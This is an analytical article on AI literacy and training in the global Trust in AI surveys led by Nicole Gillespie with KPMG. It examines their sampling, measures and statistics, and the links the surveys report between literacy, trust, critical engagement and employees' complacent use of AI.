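# AI literacy and training in the global Trust in AI surveys by Nicole Gillespie and KPMG

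## The surveys and how they measure AI literacy

The Trust in AI surveys are a series of public opinion studies on how much people trust, use and understand artificial intelligence. Nicole Gillespie, a professor of management at the University of Melbourne, leads them with Steve Lockey, a research fellow there. KPMG, an international network of accounting and consulting firms, has supported the work from the start.

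For the first survey, Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis (2020) questioned 2,575 Australians in June and July 2020. Most respondents said they understood little about AI and most wanted to know more, and in their report, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers suggested a public literacy programme. A second survey covered five countries in 2021, and a third covered 17 in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. For the fourth and largest, reported in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries. They found that only 39% had any AI training, which is one of the main reasons they call for more investment in AI education.

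The university researchers designed the 2025 study, collected and analysed the data, and wrote up the results. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne paid for it. Part of the support came through the Chair in Trust, a partnership between the university and KPMG Australia. Gillespie's title is Chair of Trust.

KPMG's sponsorship is an obvious concern because the firm sells advice on AI, and the report urges organisations to invest in AI training and governance, which they might hire KPMG to provide. The study's advisory group included KPMG's global head of artificial intelligence and its "Global Trusted AI Transformation Leader", and the report's last page lists both as contacts. Gillespie and colleagues say they took feedback from the group but ran the study independently and kept control of the reporting. This is their own assurance, so it doesn't rule out influence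 by KPMG. It helps that they publish their cut-offs, the origins of their scales and the average scores for each country, because readers can see where a headline finding depends on the researchers' choices. If KPMG did influence the study, the effect seems more likely to show in the choice of questions and the recommendations than in the percentages.

### The 2025 sample

The team collected the data online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The survey company Dynata supplied the respondents from its panels of people who have agreed to answer surveys. Each country contributed between 1,001 and 1,098 adults, and the researchers matched each national sample to official statistics on age, gender and region, to within 5 percent. They chose the countries to cover every region of the world, to include leaders in AI activity and to vary in how responsibly they govern AI.

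Professional translators translated the questionnaire into each country's main language or languages, and other translators translated it back into English to check for shifts in meaning. Two pilot studies, with 751 and 793 people, had tested the questions beforehand. The team also tried to remove inattentive respondents. It dropped those who finished implausibly fast and placed attention checks at two points in the survey. It excluded anyone who failed both checks, and anyone who failed one and also gave the same answer down a whole list, wrote nonsense in the open questions or gave implausible combinations of answers.

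These precautions are sensible but leave some gaps. The team had trouble reaching people over 65 in eight countries. In Slovenia, for example, they made up 11% of the sample instead of the 27% needed to match the population. Samples in China, Egypt and Nigeria were more urban than the population, and samples in emerging economies generally had too many university graduates. In every country, the online panels included only people who use the internet and choose to answer surveys, and matching on age, gender and region does not correct for this. People who are rarely online presumably know less about AI, so the survey's estimates of literacy may be somewhat high.

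Every country supplied about the same number of people, so a percentage for the whole sample gives Estonia as much weight as India. It is close to an average of 47 national results and is a poor guide to the percentage across the world's population. For a single country, a random sample of 1,000 would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way on a figure near 50%, so small gaps between two countries mean little.

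### Four measures of AI literacy

Gillespie and colleagues use "AI literacy" to cover both AI knowledge and AI efficacy, which respondents rate for themselves. They also give respondents a short factual test. In their statistical model of trust, AI literacy also includes AI training, so a result for "AI literacy" in that model is not a result for training alone.

**AI training** is the simplest of the measures. Respondents could report a university-level course related to AI (such as computer science or data analytics), work-based AI training, or formal or informal AI training outside work. Anyone who selected at least one counts as trained.

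This measure is very broad. People count as trained whether they have a master's degree in machine learning or attended a half-hour briefing at work. An evening of instructional videos might also count, if the respondent considers it informal training. The measure does not record how long the training lasted, what it covered, when it took place or whether it was any good. It also does not separate training in how to build AI systems from training in how to check a chatbot's answer. It can show how common some exposure to AI education is, but comparing trained and untrained people cannot show what kind of training would be worth paying for.

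**AI knowledge** rests on four questions, which the team adapted from an earlier survey by the polling company Ipsos. They ask to what extent respondents:

- "feel you know about AI"
- "feel informed about how AI is used"
- "think you understand when AI is being used"
- "feel you have the skills and knowledge necessary to use AI tools appropriately"

Answers are on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "to a very large extent", and the team combines the four into one score. The lowest two points count as low knowledge. In most charts, everyone at "to a moderate extent" or above counts as having AI knowledge.

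These questions use the verbs "feel" and "think", so they measure confidence at least as much as understanding. Respondents also answered them before the survey defined AI, so each person rated their knowledge of whatever they took the term to mean. One person might have rated their knowledge of ChatGPT, and another their knowledge of the whole field of machine learning. This makes the scores harder to compare between people, and perhaps between countries. The team had a good reason for the order, since a definition would have taught respondents something just before they rated their knowledge.

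**AI efficacy** is respondents' rating of their own ability to use AI effectively and responsibly. They rate their agreement with six statements beginning "I can" on a seven-point scale. Three concern effective use, such as skilfully using AI applications in daily work or activities, and three concern responsible use, such as "Identify potential ethical issues associated with the use of AI applications". Another statement covers the ability to "evaluate the accuracy of AI responses", which is close to what many people would mean by AI literacy. Respondents didn't have to evaluate any AI responses, so someone who wrongly believes they can spot errors scores the same as someone who can. Answering "somewhat agree" is enough to count as able. The last of the four knowledge questions is also about the skills to use AI tools, and this overlap produces some of the correlation between the two scales.

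**Awareness of AI in common technologies** is the only measure with right and wrong answers. The survey asks whether each of three technologies uses AI: social media, virtual assistants (such as Siri or Alexa) and facial recognition. Respondents can answer yes, no or don't know, and the correct answer is always yes. Because the list includes no technology that doesn't use AI, a person who guesses yes throughout gets full marks. The test is also narrower than in 2020, when Lockey and colleagues asked about 13 technologies, including email filters, ridesharing apps and driverless cars. Even a perfect score shows only that someone knows where AI operates, not whether they know that a chatbot can invent a source or what to do about it.

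The surveys allow only a partial comparison over time. The 2025 report compares AI knowledge and awareness with the 2022 results in the 17 countries included in both surveys, but its table of changes leaves out training and efficacy. The 2020 survey covered education, but only university courses and degrees in computer science, which is much narrower than what the 2025 survey counts as AI training.

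### Trust, critical engagement and complacent use

The case for AI education depends on what literacy goes together with, so the outcome measures matter as much as the literacy measures.

Trust in AI means willingness to rely on an AI system's output or to share information with it. The survey measures it with seven questions beginning "How willing are you to…", answered on a scale from completely unwilling to completely willing. "Somewhat willing" counts as trusting. To see whether a system's purpose affected the answers, the team randomly assigned each respondent to one of four cases: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources, or AI systems in general. Respondents read a short description of their case and answered with it in mind. A separate nine-item scale measures perceived trustworthiness, such as whether AI output is accurate and whether the systems are safe. Trust and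 perceived trustworthiness are closely related, but a person may think a system is fairly trustworthy and still decline to share personal data with it. A high trust score is not necessarily good, since it could reflect either well-founded confidence or credulity.

The remaining two measures concern the behaviour of people who use AI in their work or studies. Critical engagement covers how often they verify AI output before using it, consider a tool's limitations, evaluate what it produces, reflect on whether their use is appropriate and think about the ethical implications. The possible answers are never, rarely, sometimes, most of the time and always.

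The measure of complacent or inappropriate use has a longer list of items. Some are about quality, such as relying on AI output without evaluating it or making mistakes because of AI. Others are about breaking rules, such as uploading company information to a public AI tool, or about concealment, such as presenting AI-generated content as one's own. Respondents rate how often they have done each, from never to very often.

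The team uses very different cut-offs for these two measures. For complacent use, the headline percentages include everyone who did not answer "never". Gillespie and colleagues state that 66% of employees who use AI have relied on its output without evaluating it, but 24% did so only rarely and 42% did so sometimes or more often. For critical engagement, the headline counts only people who answered "most of the time" or "always". An employee who sometimes checks AI output and has skipped the check once or twice therefore counts as complacent but not as critically engaged. Either cut-off is defensible by itself, but together they make workplace behaviour look worse than a common threshold would.

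The researchers point out that respondents tend to give answers that make them look good, even in an anonymous survey, so complacent use could be more common than the figures suggest. For the same reason, people probably overstate how often they check AI output.

### Reading the statistics

The report uses three kinds of number to describe how strongly two things go together. A *correlation*, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0 means two measures have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means they rise together perfectly. Trust in AI and acceptance of AI correlate at .70, which is high for survey data. People who score above average on one usually score above average on the other.

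A *standardised coefficient*, written *B*, comes from a model with several predictors. It is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome differs, on average, when one predictor is one standard deviation higher and the others stay fixed. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) In the 2025 model the coefficient from trust to acceptance is .43, so if two people match on every other predictor and one's trust is a standard deviation higher, that person's acceptance would be, on average, .43 of a standard deviation higher. The coefficient is smaller than the correlation mainly because people who trust AI also tend to expect benefits from it, and the model accounts for those expectations separately.

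*Effect size* measures how large a difference between groups is, not how sure one can be that it exists. With 48,340 respondents, even trivial differences pass the usual tests of statistical significance. The team therefore used a stricter test (p < .001) and, when comparing groups, reported only differences with an effect size (partial eta-squared) of at least .03. If the value for trained and untrained people were .03, training would account for 3% of the variation in the outcome left unexplained by the model's other variables. By convention, .01 is small, .06 medium and .14 large, so a difference can pass the team's threshold and still be modest.

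The multi-item scales had good reliability, meaning people who scored high on one item of a scale tended to score high on its other items. This consistency does not show that people who rate their own AI skills highly have those skills.

None of these statistics can show that one thing causes another. The survey is cross-sectional, meaning each person answered it once, and nearly all its measures are self-reports. Gillespie and colleagues say in their appendix that causality "cannot and should not be inferred" from such data, but their main text is less careful and has the heading "AI literacy influences trust and acceptance". The researchers assumed the direction of the arrows in their model based on earlier theory, and a good fit with the data does not prove that direction right.

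If trained people trust AI more, training may have raised their trust. Alternatively, people who already liked AI may have sought training, or well-paid office jobs may have given people both training and good experiences with AI. Some of the association could also come from how people answer surveys, because someone who tends to give high ratings on every scale will look both literate and trusting. Comparing 2022 with 2024 does not resolve this, since the team surveyed a new sample each time. To find out what training does, researchers would need to measure the same people before and after it, ideally choosing at random who is trained first.

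## How many people have AI training and understanding

In the 2025 survey, 39% of respondents reported some form of AI training and 61% reported none. By their own ratings, 48% had low AI knowledge, 31% moderate and 21% high, yet 60% said they could use AI effectively. On the factual test, 47% did not know that social media uses AI. Since 90% use social media, at least 37% must use it without knowing that it involves AI. Fewer people were unaware that virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI, and the average share unaware across the three technologies was 36%.

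A lack of training matters more for people who use AI than for people who don't. Two-thirds of respondents (66%) use AI tools at least every few months, including 90% of people with training and 49% of people without. Combined with the training rate, these figures imply that about 46% of regular users have no AI training, or roughly three in ten of everyone surveyed. This is arguably a better guide to the need for training than the 61% of all respondents who have none, because many of them rarely or never use AI.

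### Confidence and knowledge

More people say they can use AI effectively than say they understand it. In *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) suggest this is because AI tools are easy to use. Anyone who can type a question can get an answer from a chatbot without knowing how it works. If that is the reason, people can be right when they say they know little about AI but can use it effectively. In the main report, the researchers worry that easy access may encourage people to rely on tools they don't understand.

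The share of respondents who say they can use AI effectively (60%) is eight percentage points higher than the share who report at least moderate knowledge of AI (52%). The gap looks larger when the 60% is compared with the 48% who report low knowledge. The two scales also have different answers and cut-offs, which could produce some of the difference even if respondents aren't overconfident.

Among people with AI training, 78% report at least moderate knowledge of AI and 78% think they can use it effectively. Among people without training, the figures are 36% and 48%, so the gap between knowledge and confidence comes entirely from this group. Training may bring people's knowledge up to the level of their confidence, or trained people may just rate themselves highly on everything. These figures are consistent with both explanations.

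While 62% of respondents say they can skilfully use AI in their daily work or activities, somewhat fewer (55%) say they can evaluate the accuracy of its responses, and 24% say they can't. Evaluation is probably the harder skill to judge in oneself, because people usually get no sign that they have missed an error.

The factual test allows a limited comparison between people's self-rated and actual knowledge. Gillespie and colleagues published national results on both measures for the 17 countries they surveyed in 2022 and 2024. (Their table labels the test results as awareness, but the figures are evidently the percentage *unaware*.) In 2024, Japan had the lowest average self-rating, 2.0 out of 5, and the highest share unaware, 47%. India had the highest self-rating, 3.5, and the lowest share unaware, 23%. Across all 17 countries, the correlation between self-rating and share unaware is about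 −.7, so people tend to score better in countries where they feel better informed. This is some evidence that the self-ratings track real knowledge, though a pattern among national averages may not hold among individuals.

Between 2022 and 2024, average self-rated knowledge rose most in Estonia, from 2.1 to 2.8, and in Brazil, from 2.5 to 3.0, but the share unaware barely changed in either country (from 34% to 36% in Estonia and from 26% to 27% in Brazil). In the United States, self-rated knowledge rose only from 2.4 to 2.5, but the share unaware fell from 41% to 33%. Estonians and Brazilians may have learned a good deal about chatbots, which the test does not cover, or they may have become more confident without learning much.

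### Income, age and education

The groups with the most training also rate their knowledge and efficacy highest. The table gives the percentages from Gillespie and colleagues, where "knowledge" means at least a moderate level.

| Group | AI training | AI knowledge | AI efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 39% | 52% | 60% |
| High income | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Middle income | 38% | 51% | 59% |
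| Low income | 18% | 33% | 44% |
| Aged 18–34 | 56% | 71% | 72% |
| Aged 35–54 | 41% | 54% | 63% |
| Aged 55 and over | 20% | 33% | 44% |
| University education | 50% | 60% | 66% |
| No university education | 27% | 44% | 52% |
| Students | 53% | 72% | 72% |

The income divide is the widest, with high earners almost four times as likely as low earners to have had training. Respondents placed their household on a ten-point scale from the lowest income group to the highest, and the team counted the top three points, chosen by only 13% of the sample, as high income. The measure reflects where people think they stand within their own country, so a "high-income" respondent in Nigeria may earn less than a "low-income" one in Norway.

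Part of the education divide exists because university courses count as AI training, and people who never went to university could not have taken one. The age, education and income divides also overlap, since young people in many countries are more likely to have degrees and graduates tend to earn more. The table compares one characteristic at a time, so it can't show how much income matters among people of the same age and education.

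Men and women did not differ meaningfully on any of the main measures in 2025. By contrast, Lockey and colleagues' 2020 survey of Australians found that 72% of women and 49% of men rated their knowledge of AI as low. The two surveys cover different countries, so it isn't clear that the gap has closed in Australia.

Among employees, 47% had some AI training. Employees and students make up almost three-quarters of the sample, which implies that only about 17% of the remaining respondents had any. Many of those remaining respondents are presumably retired, so an employer's training programme would not reach them.

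The report also states that 46% of employees have at least moderate AI knowledge and 51% can use AI effectively, but these figures are probably a mistake. They are identical to the results for all respondents in advanced economies. Employees are also two-thirds of the sample, so if only 46% of them had at least moderate knowledge, about 64% of everyone else would need to have it to produce the overall figure of 52%. That is unlikely, since people who aren't employees have so little training. The true figures for employees are more likely above the overall averages than below them.

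### Differences between countries

In emerging economies, 50% of respondents had AI training, compared with 32% in advanced economies. The highest rates were in Nigeria (71%), Egypt (70%), and India and China (both 64%). The lowest were in Hungary (19%), Germany (20%), and Japan and the Czech Republic (both 21%). The rate was 28% in the United States, 27% in the United Kingdom and 24% in Australia. Gillespie and colleagues report that half of Australians use AI regularly, about twice the share who have had training.

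Training rates vary widely within both economic groups. Hungary, which has the lowest rate of all, counts as an emerging economy, as do Poland (29%) and Romania (33%). Lithuania counts as advanced, but its 50% rate matches the emerging average. A country's training rate also does not reliably indicate how well its people think they understand AI. Lithuanians are far more likely than Poles to have had training, but they rate their knowledge lower (2.5 against 2.8 out of 5) and their efficacy about the same (4.4 against 4.5 out of 7). The survey's broad definition of training may partly explain this.

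Because every country counts about equally, the global figure of 39% is close to a simple average of the 47 national results. With 30 advanced economies at 32% and 17 emerging economies at 50%, the calculation is:

(30 × 32 + 17 × 50) ÷ 47 = 1,810 ÷ 47 ≈ 38.5

The small difference from 39% comes from rounding the two group averages. The choice of countries affects the result. If the team had surveyed 17 advanced and 30 emerging economies with the same group averages, the "global" figure would have been about 43%.

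An average weighted by population would be higher still, probably a little above 50%, because India and China have more than half of the people in the 47 countries. It would not necessarily be more accurate, because it would rely heavily on samples from emerging economies, which are the least representative in the survey.

The samples in emerging economies included too many graduates. In India, 87% of respondents had a university degree, as did 82% in Egypt, 78% in Nigeria and 76% in China. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that online samples in emerging economies also tend to be younger, richer and more urban than the population. Nearly all of these characteristics are associated with more AI training, so the 64% for India is best read as a figure for educated Indians who answer online surveys.

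A rough calculation suggests that education explains only part of the gap in AI training between emerging and advanced economies. Across the whole survey, 50% of people with a university education and 27% of people without one had AI training. If those rates applied everywhere, about 47% of a sample with India's share of graduates would have had training, compared with about 34% of a sample with Germany's share (31%). Education would then account for about 13 points of the 44-point gap between the two countries.

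Gillespie and colleagues also compared the economic groups and the individual countries after adjusting for age and education, and the differences were still large enough to pass their threshold. This is good evidence that emerging economies don't lead merely because their samples contain more young graduates. However, the adjustment can't account for people the survey didn't reach. An Indian without a degree who belongs to an online survey panel is probably more familiar with technology than one who is rarely online, so the gap between the general populations could be much smaller than the gap between the samples.

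Differences in how people answer surveys may also contribute to the gap between emerging and advanced economies. People in emerging economies are 18 points more likely to report at least moderate knowledge of AI (64% against 46%) and 23 points more likely to report efficacy (74% against 51%). On the factual test the gap is only nine points, with 70% aware that the technologies use AI compared with 61% in advanced economies. A share of correct answers isn't directly comparable with a share of people above a cut-off, but the pattern is what one would expect if respondents in emerging economies rated themselves more generously. Even the nine-point gap could be inflated, because "yes" is always the correct answer and people in some countries may be more inclined to say it.

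### Changes since 2020

When the surveys began in 2020, only 51% of the Australians whom Lockey and colleagues questioned had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year. Of those surveyed, 61% rated their knowledge of AI as low and 12% rated it as high. Although 78% used social media, 59% did not know that it uses AI. Thirteen percent had taken at least one university course in computer science, and 7% had a degree in computer science or engineering.

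The 2021 survey added Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Gillespie and colleagues compared the surveys and found that awareness of AI and of its use in common applications had risen in all five countries by late 2022. Across all 17 countries surveyed in 2022, 82% of people had heard of AI, but 49% were unclear about how and when it is used, and 41% did not know that it is a key part of common applications.

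Neither self-rated knowledge of AI nor results on the factual test improved after the release of ChatGPT. In the same 17 countries, average self-rated knowledge was 2.6 out of 5 in both 2022 and 2024, according to Gillespie and colleagues. The share unaware that social media uses AI was 44% in 2022 and 46% in 2024. Yet over the same period, the share of employees who use AI at work at all rose from 54% to 67%, and the share who said their organisation uses it rose from 34% to 71%.

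Although the average was stable, self-rated knowledge rose in Estonia and Brazil, as already noted, and in the Netherlands (from 2.0 to 2.4). It fell in South Korea (from 3.1 to 2.7) and Finland (from 2.6 to 2.3), and in both countries the share of people who did not recognise AI in common technologies rose by more than ten percentage points. China's result is unclear because the report's text lists it among the countries where knowledge increased, but the accompanying table shows a drop from 3.5 to 3.1.

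People may have learned about AI between 2022 and 2024 even though their self-ratings stayed flat. Most people thought of "AI" as covering much more in 2024 than in 2022, so someone who had learned a lot could still feel no better informed about the whole subject. The test results make this explanation less convincing but don't rule it out, because they concern technologies already familiar in 2022. The survey can't show whether people became better at using chatbots or at spotting their errors.

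More recent publications suggest that workplace training still lags behind AI use. PwC's *Companies risk losing their most AI-savvy employees while leaving majority behind* (2026), a September press release, describes a growing divide in AI skills, with access to learning and development falling as AI use accelerates. In October, Canadian HR Reporter's *AI use is up, but worker training is falling behind* (2026) and O'Reilly's *Employee AI Use Is Moving Faster Than Training and Governance* (2026) drew similar conclusions. O'Reilly sells technology training and PwC sells advice to employers, so both, like KPMG, have a commercial interest in the problem.

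These publications are about workers, and none provides a newer figure to replace the 39%. AI training can become more common while still falling behind AI use. PwC reported a decline in access to learning in general, which could happen even as AI courses spread. The 2025 survey's data are almost two years old, and the share of people with some AI training may have risen considerably since they were collected.

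## How literacy relates to trust and careful use

The 2025 survey found low AI literacy and low trust in AI. Its data on individuals show that people who report more AI literacy tend to trust AI more, although the link is modest once other attitudes are taken into account. *Tension Between AI benefits, Risks & Highlights a 'Governance Gap'*, from Jersey Finance, the promotional body for Jersey's finance industry, also states that low trust in AI "correlates with low levels of AI literacy". Its evidence is that 46% of people are willing to trust AI and 39% have had training, but two global percentages can't show a correlation.

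### The model of trust and acceptance

Gillespie and colleagues used structural equation modelling, which measures each attitude with several survey questions, allows for error in those measurements, and estimates how the attitudes relate to one another. Their model has four predictors. Three are AI literacy, the benefits people expect from AI, and the risks they worry about. The fourth combines the belief that current laws and safeguards make AI safe with confidence in governments, companies and other institutions to use it in the public interest.

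In the model, each predictor is linked to trust, and trust is linked to acceptance of AI with a coefficient of .43. Each predictor also has a direct link to acceptance. To get a predictor's total link to acceptance, one multiplies its coefficient on trust by .43 and adds the direct link:

- Literacy: .12 + (.11 × .43) ≈ .17
- Safeguards and institutions: .17 + (.62 × .43) ≈ .44

| Predictor | Link to trust | Direct link to acceptance | Total link to acceptance |
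|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | .11 | .12 | .17 |
| Expected benefits | .23 | .22 | .32 |
| Perceived risks | −.08 | −.05 | −.08 |
| Safeguards and confidence in institutions | .62 | .17 | .44 |

People who score one standard deviation higher on literacy score about a sixth of a standard deviation higher on acceptance, on average. Trust mediates less than a third of this association. The total association for institutions is more than two and a half times as large, and trust mediates most of it.

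The .62 for institutions may be inflated, because the questions overlap with those on trust. "Trust" in this model includes perceived trustworthiness, which covers whether people think AI systems are safe and secure. Someone who thinks AI is safe will probably also say that current laws are enough to make it safe. This overlap may be one reason the model accounts for as much as 79% of the variation in trust.

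The .11 for literacy could be too low or too high. AI knowledge and efficacy correlate with expecting and experiencing benefits from AI at .31 to .45. If learning about AI leads people to expect more from it and therefore trust it more, that trust appears in the model as an effect of expected benefits, not literacy, and .11 is too low. But if people who already trust AI use it more and come to feel more skilled, part of the .11 is an effect of trust on literacy, and the figure is too high. Gillespie and colleagues note that a similar model fitted their 2022 data. That is good evidence that the pattern is stable, but they assumed the same directions of effect both times, so it doesn't show that those directions are correct.

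### Does literacy raise trust?

Of people with AI training, 60% are willing to trust AI and 50% report high acceptance of it, compared with 37% and 23% of people without training. Gillespie and colleagues describe trained people as "almost twice as likely" to trust and accept AI. The ratio is about 1.6 for trust and slightly more than two for high acceptance.

Trained people also tend to be richer and younger, and richer and younger people trust AI more. Among high earners, 69% trust AI, compared with 32% of low earners. If training made no difference to trust among people with the same income, trained people would still trust AI more because more of them are high earners. Based on the size, training rate and trust rate of each income group, about 50% of trained people and 44% of untrained people would trust AI. Income would then account for about six points of the 23-point gap in trust between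 trained and untrained people.

The same calculation gives roughly three points each for age, university education and living in an emerging economy. These characteristics overlap, so the total is probably less than the sum of 15 points. But the income groups are very broad, with 72% of people in the middle one, and a finer breakdown might explain more. Demographics probably account for a good part of the gap but not all of it.

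Some of the rest may reflect enthusiasm for AI. Trained people are more likely to expect benefits from AI (89% versus 79%) and less likely to think it needs regulation, but they are about as concerned about its risks as everyone else. This pattern could appear if people who like AI sign up for courses, or if the courses mainly promote AI.

Between 2022 and 2024, Brazilians' average self-rated knowledge of AI rose from 2.5 to 3.0 out of 5, but their willingness to rely on AI fell from 5.0 to 4.4 out of 7. The share of Brazilians worried about AI rose from 49% to 75%, and the share who thought its benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44%.

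As in Brazil, average willingness to rely on AI fell in all eight countries where average knowledge rose, out of the 17 surveyed in both 2022 and 2024. Across the 17 countries, average knowledge and average willingness to rely on AI correlated at about .96 in 2024, but the changes in the two since 2022 correlated at only about −.1. Knowledge rose most in Estonia, where willingness to rely on AI barely moved (4.1 to 4.0). Willingness fell most in Japan (4.0 to 3.3), where knowledge hardly changed. The −.1 is imprecise because it is based on only 17 countries and rounded averages. Still, if knowledge did much to raise trust, we would expect some sign of it here, and lasting differences between countries probably explain much of the very high correlation in 2024.

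None of this proves that knowledge has no effect on trust. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys changed a great deal, and Brazilians might have trusted AI even less if they had not learned about it. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that trust fell because people who used AI more became more aware of its limitations. If they are right, one kind of learning lowers trust, which is the opposite of what their model implies for literacy. Both could be true if people trust AI more when they feel skilled and less when they see it make mistakes.

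### Tested and self-rated literacy

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Gillespie and colleagues. They first asked four groups of people whether those who know more about AI want to use it more, and between 64% and 74% of each group said yes. In seven studies, they then found that people with lower AI literacy were generally more inclined to use AI.

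Six of these studies measured literacy with a test of 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions. Among 234 undergraduates, those with lower scores were more willing to have a chatbot help with writing assignments. Among 401 online workers, those with lower scores had used AI tools more often in the previous six months, even after adjusting for general knowledge and readiness to adopt new technology. In a third study, 1,006 Americans were asked whether they would prefer a person or an AI to do tasks such as inventing a recipe or a funny story. Each additional correct answer on the 25-question test was associated with a shift towards the person of about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

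Tully and colleagues explain this by suggesting that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Low scorers agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and in a further study they reported more awe. But they also rated AI as less capable and feared its effects on humanity more than high scorers did. The last study supports the explanation, since low scorers were keener than high scorers on AI for tasks that seem to need distinctly human traits, but less keen for tasks that don't.

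The remaining study compared 27 countries and found more receptivity to AI where literacy was lower. It measured literacy with an index of AI "talent" based on sources such as job titles, programming activity and online courses. This makes it weaker evidence about the public, because people can be poorly informed about AI even in a country with many AI engineers.

Tested and self-rated literacy could give opposite results for several reasons. Self-ratings include confidence, so a confident person who knows little scores high on Gillespie and colleagues' measure and low on Tully and colleagues' test. Some people also give high ratings on every scale, which can make self-rated literacy correlate with trust but doesn't raise test scores. And a test can reward knowledge that makes AI seem less impressive, such as how a chatbot can sound empathetic without feeling anything. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues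 (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, also describe a misalignment between self-reported and objective measures.

The outcomes differ too, because wanting to use AI is different from trusting it. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with conversational AI, people who rated their own AI literacy higher relied on the AI more but trusted its competence less. The paper suggests that its literacy measure may partly reflect confidence.

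But the type of measure can't be the whole explanation. On Gillespie and colleagues' factual test, people in countries with more correct answers are more willing to rely on AI, with a correlation of about .7 across the 17 countries. This may be because the test covers only where AI is used, not how it works, and because people who tend to say yes score higher on it.

The effect of literacy may also depend on how much people already know. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review of research on trust and education, concludes that literacy recalibrates trust instead of simply raising it. According to the review, novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate literacy have the best-calibrated trust, and very experienced users may rely on it too much. A single coefficient such as .11 would not show this pattern. In a survey of teachers described in the review, those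 with more understanding and confidence saw both more benefits and more to worry about, whereas the trained people in the 2025 survey saw more benefits but were no more worried.

The survey therefore supports the conclusion that people who feel capable with AI trust it somewhat more, but not that teaching people how AI works would raise their trust. Such teaching could leave their trust unchanged or even lower it, which would not be a failure if they had trusted AI too much before.

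### What predicts critical engagement at work

Gillespie and colleagues built two further models from the answers of employees whose organisations use AI. One predicts how often they use AI at work, and the other predicts their critical engagement with it. Literacy is the strongest predictor in both, with coefficients of .46 for use and .41 for critical engagement.

The other predictors of critical engagement are trust in AI at work (−.24), performance benefits from AI (.21), responsible AI governance by the employer (.11) and negative experiences of AI at work (.06). Governance means practices such as monitoring AI systems and making someone accountable for them. Employers' broader support for AI, including support for AI literacy, had no discernible independent link to critical engagement. The researchers think this is because the model already includes employees' literacy, which such support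 would improve.

The −.24 for trust is the clearest warning in the survey against treating trust as a goal in itself. It is easy to misread, though. It compares employees who have the same literacy and get the same benefits from AI, while in reality trusting employees tend to have more of both. Trust in AI at work correlates at .53 with positive impacts of AI and at between .23 and .45 with knowledge, efficacy and training. A rough estimate of the overall relationship between trust and critical engagement is:

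−.24 + (.41 × .23 to .45) + (.21 × .53) ≈ −.03 to .06

Overall, employees who trust AI probably check its output about as much as other employees do. But among people with similar skills and experience, those who trust AI more seem to examine it less.

AI education could in theory make people less careful by raising their trust in AI, but the coefficients suggest this effect would be small. If the .11 link between literacy and trust also held at work, the loss in critical engagement would be .11 × .24, or about .03, compared with the direct link of .41 between literacy and critical engagement.

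The .41 should be discounted somewhat, because the efficacy and critical engagement questions both cover evaluating AI output and thinking about ethics. To some extent, it shows only that people who say they can check AI output also say they do. People who want to appear competent are also likely to give high answers to both sets of questions.

Training alone has a much weaker relationship with critical engagement. Of employees with AI training, 53% engage critically most of the time or always, compared with 40% of those without it. The effect size is .03, or a correlation of about .17 (the square root of .03). Most of the .41 therefore seems to come from how people rate their own knowledge and skills rather than whether they have taken a course.

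### Complacent use among trained employees

Trained employees also report more complacent or inappropriate use than untrained employees (63% vs. 46%). This doesn't fit well with the view that training makes people careful. Trained employees use AI more and so have more chances to misuse it, but the difference remained when Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for how often people use AI at work. However, the effect size is small (.03) and only just reaches the researchers' threshold for reporting a difference.

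Younger and higher-earning employees also report more misuse, at rates of 65% for those under 35 and 70% for high earners. Both groups are more likely to have had training, so age or income may explain part of the difference between trained and untrained employees.

Some of the apparent contradiction arises because even a single lapse counts as complacent use, so an employee who nearly always checks AI output can fall into both groups. The same low threshold affects the headline figure that 66% rely on unchecked output. *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, an article in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, presents this figure with the words "Many rely on AI output without evaluating accuracy". The figure covers only employees who use AI at work, and it falls to 42%, which is still high, when those who have rarely relied on unchecked output are excluded.

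Counting rare lapses also makes it hard to adjust fully for how often people use AI. The top answer on the frequency scale is "multiple times a day", so people who use AI three times a day and fifty times a day are in the same category. If trained employees tend to be the heavier users in that category, they will have had more opportunities for an occasional lapse.

Gillespie and colleagues offer three explanations of their own:

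- These employees may have started using AI before their employers had guidelines, and formed bad habits.
- They may trust AI too much.
- They may feel that their knowledge or seniority entitles them to decide how to use it.

The second explanation fits the −.24 for trust, and all three are plausible, but the survey did not test them.

Alternatively, trained employees may misuse AI no more than others but recognise or admit it more readily. Several questions require respondents to judge their own conduct, such as whether they have broken a policy, used AI in a way that "could be considered inappropriate" or made a mistake because of AI. An employee who has never learned that chatbots invent facts may not notice the resulting mistakes.

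In the survey, behaviour such as breaking AI policies or uploading company information to public tools is most common among employees whose organisation bans generative AI (67%) or has a policy on it (56%), and much less common where there is no policy (33%). This may be partly because employees without a policy have none to break. Employers may also introduce bans because their staff are already misusing AI.

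Better recognition is unlikely to explain everything. People don't need training to know whether they put less effort into their work because they could rely on AI, or whether they hid their use of it. Students rate their AI knowledge highly, and about half regularly engage critically with AI, a similar share to employees. Yet 76% of students who use AI in their studies have relied on its output without evaluating it, ten percentage points more than employees. The comparison is loose because students use AI more often, but it suggests that feeling knowledgeable does little to prevent unchecked use.

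Researchers would need to observe behaviour directly to tell whether one group of employees misuses AI more or is just more honest about it. For example, they could give trained and untrained employees AI output with known errors and count how many errors each group catches.

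## The call for investment in AI education

Gillespie and colleagues want governments, employers and education providers to invest more in AI education. They ask governments to fund public training in AI and to tell people about their legal rights, since most respondents knew of no laws that apply to AI. They also ask whether advanced economies, where fewer people have had training, need to spend more.

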